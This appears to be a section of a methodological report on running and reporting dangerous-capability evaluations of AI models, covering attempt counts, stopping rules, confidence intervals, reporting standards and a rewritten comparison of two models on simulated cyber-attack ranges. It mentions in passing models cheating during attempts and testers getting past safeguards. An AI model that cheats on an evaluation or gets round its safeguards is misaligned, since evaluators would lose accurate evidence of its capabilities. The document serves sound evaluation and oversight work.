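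*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of dangerous capabilities tend to underestimate the worst case, and that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability. An evaluator who agrees should treat the upper confidence limit as too low, no matter how many attempts it is based on.

### When another attempt is worth its cost

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a medical test is useful only if its result could change the treatment. Likewise, another attempt at a cyber range is useful only if its result could change a decision.

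Suppose a model is either dangerous, with a 30% chance of success per attempt, or unable to do the task at all, and an evaluator considers both equally likely. A false alarm costs $1 million and a miss $10 million, so the threshold for precautions is 9.1%. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the model is dangerous is

P = 0.7^n / (1 + 0.7^n)

The probability that the model has the capability falls to 10.5% after six failures and 7.6% after seven, so the seventh failure changes the decision from precaution to release. An eighth attempt has a 2.3% chance of succeeding and preventing a $10 million mistake, so it is worth about $228,000. At $168 per attempt, the evaluator should continue until 28 attempts have failed. If the test is sound, the usual five to twelve attempts are too few for stakes like these.

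Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the setup would make even a dangerous model fail every time, perhaps because the token budget is too small. The formula becomes

P = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^n) / (1.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^n)

However many attempts fail, P never drops below 0.1/1.1, which is the 9.1% threshold. No number of failures can therefore justify release, and the money for more attempts is better spent on finding out whether the setup prevents the model from showing the ability.

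One way to check whether the token budget is holding down a model's success rate is to raise the budget and see whether the rate rises. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of ten attempts, and doubling the budget adds 5 points. Doubling the budget then reduces the total error more than doubling the number of attempts if, before the increase, the success rate was more than about 15 points below what the model can achieve. With 30 attempts instead of ten, that threshold is only about 7 points. The two options cost roughly the same if every attempt uses its full budget.

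When a score is an average over many tasks, repeated attempts at each task soon add little precision. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed every time or failed every time. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single attempt per problem.

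AISI's 21 expert hacking tasks already get five attempts each. Unlimited further attempts would narrow GPT-5.5's margin of error only from 15.9 points to about 14.5, and adding about four new tasks of the same kind would narrow it by the same amount.

A few repeats are still necessary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose result on each of 880 coding tasks never changes. One attempt per task would then be enough, but an evaluator who makes only one can't know that. After two or three attempts per task, the evaluator can concentrate further attempts on tasks whose results vary. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) develops a method for this, based on a classical survey-sampling rule that allocates attempts to each task in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. Tasks that the model solves half the time therefore get the most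 attempts, with few going to those it always solves.

New tasks also protect against some setup errors. A second range, built separately, is unlikely to have the same misconfigured router as Zero Energy. But if the evaluator gives the agent too few tokens on every range, adding ranges won't fix that.

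## What a report of a dangerous-capability evaluation should state

Several calculations so far needed a guess because an evaluator left out a number. For example, AISI's summary of the Zero Energy results omits how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol had, and GPT-5.5's published count on The Last Ones changed twice without explanation. One sentence from the evaluator would have cleared up either problem, whereas running more attempts would not have helped.

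Standards bodies, governments and researchers have begun writing rules for reporting AI evaluations. Most are for benchmarks with many short questions, and they work less well for evaluations with a few long attempts at one task.

### What existing standards require

The most detailed reporting standard is STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

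Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", such as a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs, so a report that gives only the interval earns half a point.

STREAM includes sample answers for developers to imitate. One gives a mean score of 47.3% with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten runs of the whole benchmark. It leaves out how the interval was calculated and what kind of variation it covers. Another sample answer gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same score. If that is the variation between runs, the normal approximation gives 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points either side, which almost matches the published interval. The interval would then be right for a claim about the benchmark's own questions but too narrow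 for a claim about similar questions.

None of the 28 criteria covers why testing ended or which runs the evaluator excluded. This omission matters for a third model answer, which describes generating up to three more responses to any question that scores low on the first try. If the evaluator keeps the best response, a model with a 30% chance of passing per response will pass 76% of the time. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the result is pass@4, and a reader could easily mistake it for an ordinary pass rate.

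In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists the "number of trials per test item" as a setting and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter". That requirement alone wouldn't determine how many runs evaluators should make. The researchers made five per task in their own study of 14 models.

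The draft also advises evaluators only to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so they can follow it and still publish only an average.

The second NIST document, AI 800-3, is about analysis. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the success probability p of a model at a task satisfies

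ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the task

where the difficulties follow a normal distribution. Fitting this to every result at once separates a model's accuracy on the tasks in the test from its expected accuracy on similar tasks. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks and says that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It needs results from many tasks, however, so it doesn't help with a single cyber range.

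Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union agreed on common guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to "run multiple trials per item", balance the number against their budget, and document the choice. It also recommends uncertainty measures and a power analysis to choose the number of test items. It does not cover how to interpret results or test AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

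According to a footnote in the same document, the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Roughly, this means that the result should not come from a faulty test, that it should hold outside the laboratory, and that others should be able to obtain it again. These are the right aims, but they don't specify how many attempts to run or how wide an interval can be.

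CONSORT is the checklist medical journals use for reports of randomised trials. Its 2010 version requires an explanation of "any interim analyses and stopping guidelines", the reason the trial ended, and each group's "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons". It has no item for repeated attempts by one participant or for a token budget, because neither exists in an ordinary drug trial.

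NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance at a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Many uplift studies are randomised trials, so NIST could adopt CONSORT's items on stopping and exclusions almost unchanged.

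### What evaluators report in practice

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to check the developers' spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

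These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers probably disclosed less. They also predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is improving.

An unexplained test condition can make two models of different ability appear tied. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they must pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models.

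Reports from late 2026 are still uneven. AISI accounted for the interrupted attempt on Zero Energy but did not state how many attempts Sol had, and Irregular did not state how many attempts were behind GPT-6 Astra's scores. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from earlier in the year, was better because it included margins of error that allowed for variation between tasks. NIST includes the problem in its list of open questions about measuring AI, where it says that many benchmark reports "ignore uncertainty".

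Academic papers often omit the conditions of the test as well. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Of those that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% said whether this reasoning was turned on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit covers applied research in fields such as medicine and law, so its percentages don't describe developers' safety reports. Those reports should still state the test conditions, because a pass rate without a date, a model version and settings can't be compared with another.

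### A proposed standard

A report of a dangerous-capability evaluation should contain seven things. The first and the fifth have to exist in writing before the first attempt.

1. The claim and its margin. Name the models, the task and which of the five claims the test is meant to support. For a claim of equality or of no added danger, give the margin and the harm it is based on. Any result can pass with a margin chosen afterwards. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, similarly want evaluators to agree on danger thresholds while designing a test, so that nobody argues about them once the results are in. Canada's innovation ministry, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also puts the purpose of the evaluation first.

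2. Successes and attempts, for every model and every task. This includes tasks that no model solved and tasks the evaluator dropped. "Could not complete the range" is not a result without a number of attempts. If a count replaces an earlier one, say whether it comes from new attempts, a new scoring or a different model version.

3. Interrupted, excluded and rescored attempts, with the reason for each. A single interrupted attempt moved the lower limit for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy by ten points. Attempts in which the model cheated belong here too, because evaluators can reasonably disagree about how to score them.

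4. An interval for each pass rate and each difference, with its level and method. Say also whether it applies to these tasks only or to tasks like them, because the second interval can be much wider.

5. The stopping rule. Give the planned number of attempts, the points at which anyone looked at the results, and the reason testing ended. The same count can have a different interval under a different stopping rule.

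6. The conditions. These are the exact model checkpoint, the token and time limits, the tools, the prompts, the safeguards that were on or off, the defences in the network, and known faults such as Zero Energy's misconfigured router. They determine which success probability the attempts measured.

7. The result of every attempt, where that is safe. A line per attempt with the outcome, tokens, time, cost and last milestone is enough. Readers could then compare the speed of the two Astra models properly or pair two models' results by task, which AISI's published averages don't allow.

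The first item needs more precision than it usually gets. An example answer in STREAM lists five signs of elevated concern, one of which is that testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. The developer in the example had shared the list with the British and American institutes beforehand, which is good practice. But the 40% could apply to the observed rate or to the true rate. If the safeguards fail half the time, a test of ten attempts has a 17% chance of showing a rate below 40%, and the developer would then record no concern. A safer rule is to require the upper confidence limit to be below 40%. With ten attempts and the exact one-sided 95% limit, the safeguards would pass only if testers got past them at most once.

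Sixth, the report should separate the attempts an evaluator used to improve the prompts from those that count toward the published pass rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting a benchmark's questions into separate sets for exploring, tuning and final testing. An evaluator with only one cyber range can split the attempts instead. Suppose an evaluator tries four prompts, with five attempts each, and the model's true success probability is 30% with all of them. The highest of the four pass rates will average 51%. Choosing the most effective prompt makes sense when the aim is to find out how dangerous a model is, but the published rate should come from new attempts with that prompt.

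A report should also list all the test's settings, because small losses from each can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a test with nine settings, each of which lets a model show 90% of its ability. If these effects multiply, the test shows only 39% of what the model can do. The figure is only an illustration, because real settings interact.

### How many attempts each claim needs

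The next table collects the tests and numbers from the earlier sections. Unless otherwise noted, the counts for comparisons give 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Claim | Evidence required | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | One success, checked for cheating | For a 95% chance of seeing one: 9 if the true rate is 30%, 29 if it is 10%, 299 if it is 1% |
| It does it this often | Exact or Wilson interval | At a pass rate near 30%: 25 for an interval 40 points wide, 91 for 20 points, 343 for 10 points |
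| It does it more often than another model | Boschloo's or Fisher's test, chosen beforehand | Per model: about 10 for 80% against 20%, 42 for 60% against 30%, 293 for 30% against 20% |
| It does it as often as another model | Two one-sided tests with a preset margin | Per model, both at 30%: 90 for a 20-point margin, 360 for 10 points |
| It does it no more often than an older model | Non-inferiority test at the one-sided 2.5% level | Per model, both at 30%: 83 for a 20-point margin, 330 for 10 points |
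| It cannot do it | Exact upper limit after no success | 59 to get below 5%, 299 to get below 1%; no number shows zero |

The fifth row is the one-sided version of the equality claim. The counts in the third row come from the normal approximation, so Fisher's test needs a few more trials.

All the counts are for a single task, so a claim about company networks in general also needs a sample of networks. The last row assumes that a success rate of 5% or 1% per attempt is low enough, which depends on how often an attacker can retry.

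### Rewriting the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 comparison

The Decoder reported in a headline that GPT-5.5 "matches" Claude Mythos in AISI's cyber attack tests. Under the proposed standard, the story might read as follows.

> GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview can both capture The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from 26 points lower than GPT-5.5's to 44 points higher (95% interval, Newcombe's method). Nobody set a margin for calling the models equal. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens and began with a foothold inside the network, which was poorly defended and had no active defenders. On 21 expert hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos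 Preview 68.6%, with a margin of error of about 22 points on the difference.

The new headline leads with the claim the evidence best supports. A company with a similar network also has more reason to care about that claim than about which model is ahead.

AISI would still have to state whether it had planned ten attempts, whether it excluded any, and why OpenAI's system card gave GPT-5.5 only 1 success in 10. With the per-task scores, a reader could also replace the 22-point margin with a narrower paired margin.

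Similarly, a report of May's counts could state that the newer Mythos checkpoint did better than GPT-5.5 in this series, but not that it is twice as good.

### Cost, deadlines and sensitive details

The standard adds little work because it mostly concerns attempts the evaluator has already made. An evaluator with a budget for ten attempts can comply in full by making a weaker claim. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template, and a similar one for cyber ranges would be shorter.

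The harm to a developer's reputation is harder to dismiss. A developer that writes "we can't rule out a 26-point increase" looks worse than a competitor that writes "no significant difference", even if both have the same counts. If adoption is voluntary, whoever goes first is therefore at a disadvantage. Regulators, or the institutes that test several companies' models, could remove that disadvantage by applying the same rules to everyone.

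Evaluators can set the claim, the margin and the stopping rule before they have the model. This helps when release deadlines leave little time for testing, as when AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. The International Network describes preregistration as approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work on the model begins, so much of the writing happens before the deadline period.

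A deadline can also bias the results, which is one reason to report why testing ended. Suppose successful attempts take about 15 hours, while failed ones run for 40 hours until their budget runs out. If an evaluator starts ten attempts together and stops after 24 hours, every completed attempt will be a success. The report has to list the unfinished attempts, or a model that succeeds three times in ten will appear never to fail.

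A report can reasonably withhold transcripts of successful attacks and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because attackers could learn from them. It can also withhold test material, because future models may train on it once it is published. Counts, intervals and stopping rules carry much less risk, because they don't include instructions for an attack. Costs and success rates could help a criminal choose a model, but AISI's figures for Zero Energy already include both.

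STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report if an independent third party sees them and confirms this in writing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and sometimes its regulators. It also proposes that findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, AISI's April result for Mythos Preview would have expired when the newer checkpoint replaced the old one.

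Outside access would also mean that readers no longer have to trust the developer to report every attempt, a problem no checklist can fix. A developer could run three series of ten attempts and publish only the one with the fewest successes. If the model's true success probability is 30%, the lowest of the three success rates averages 18%, and the published report could still look complete under all seven items. An auditor with access to the full logs could find the other twenty attempts.
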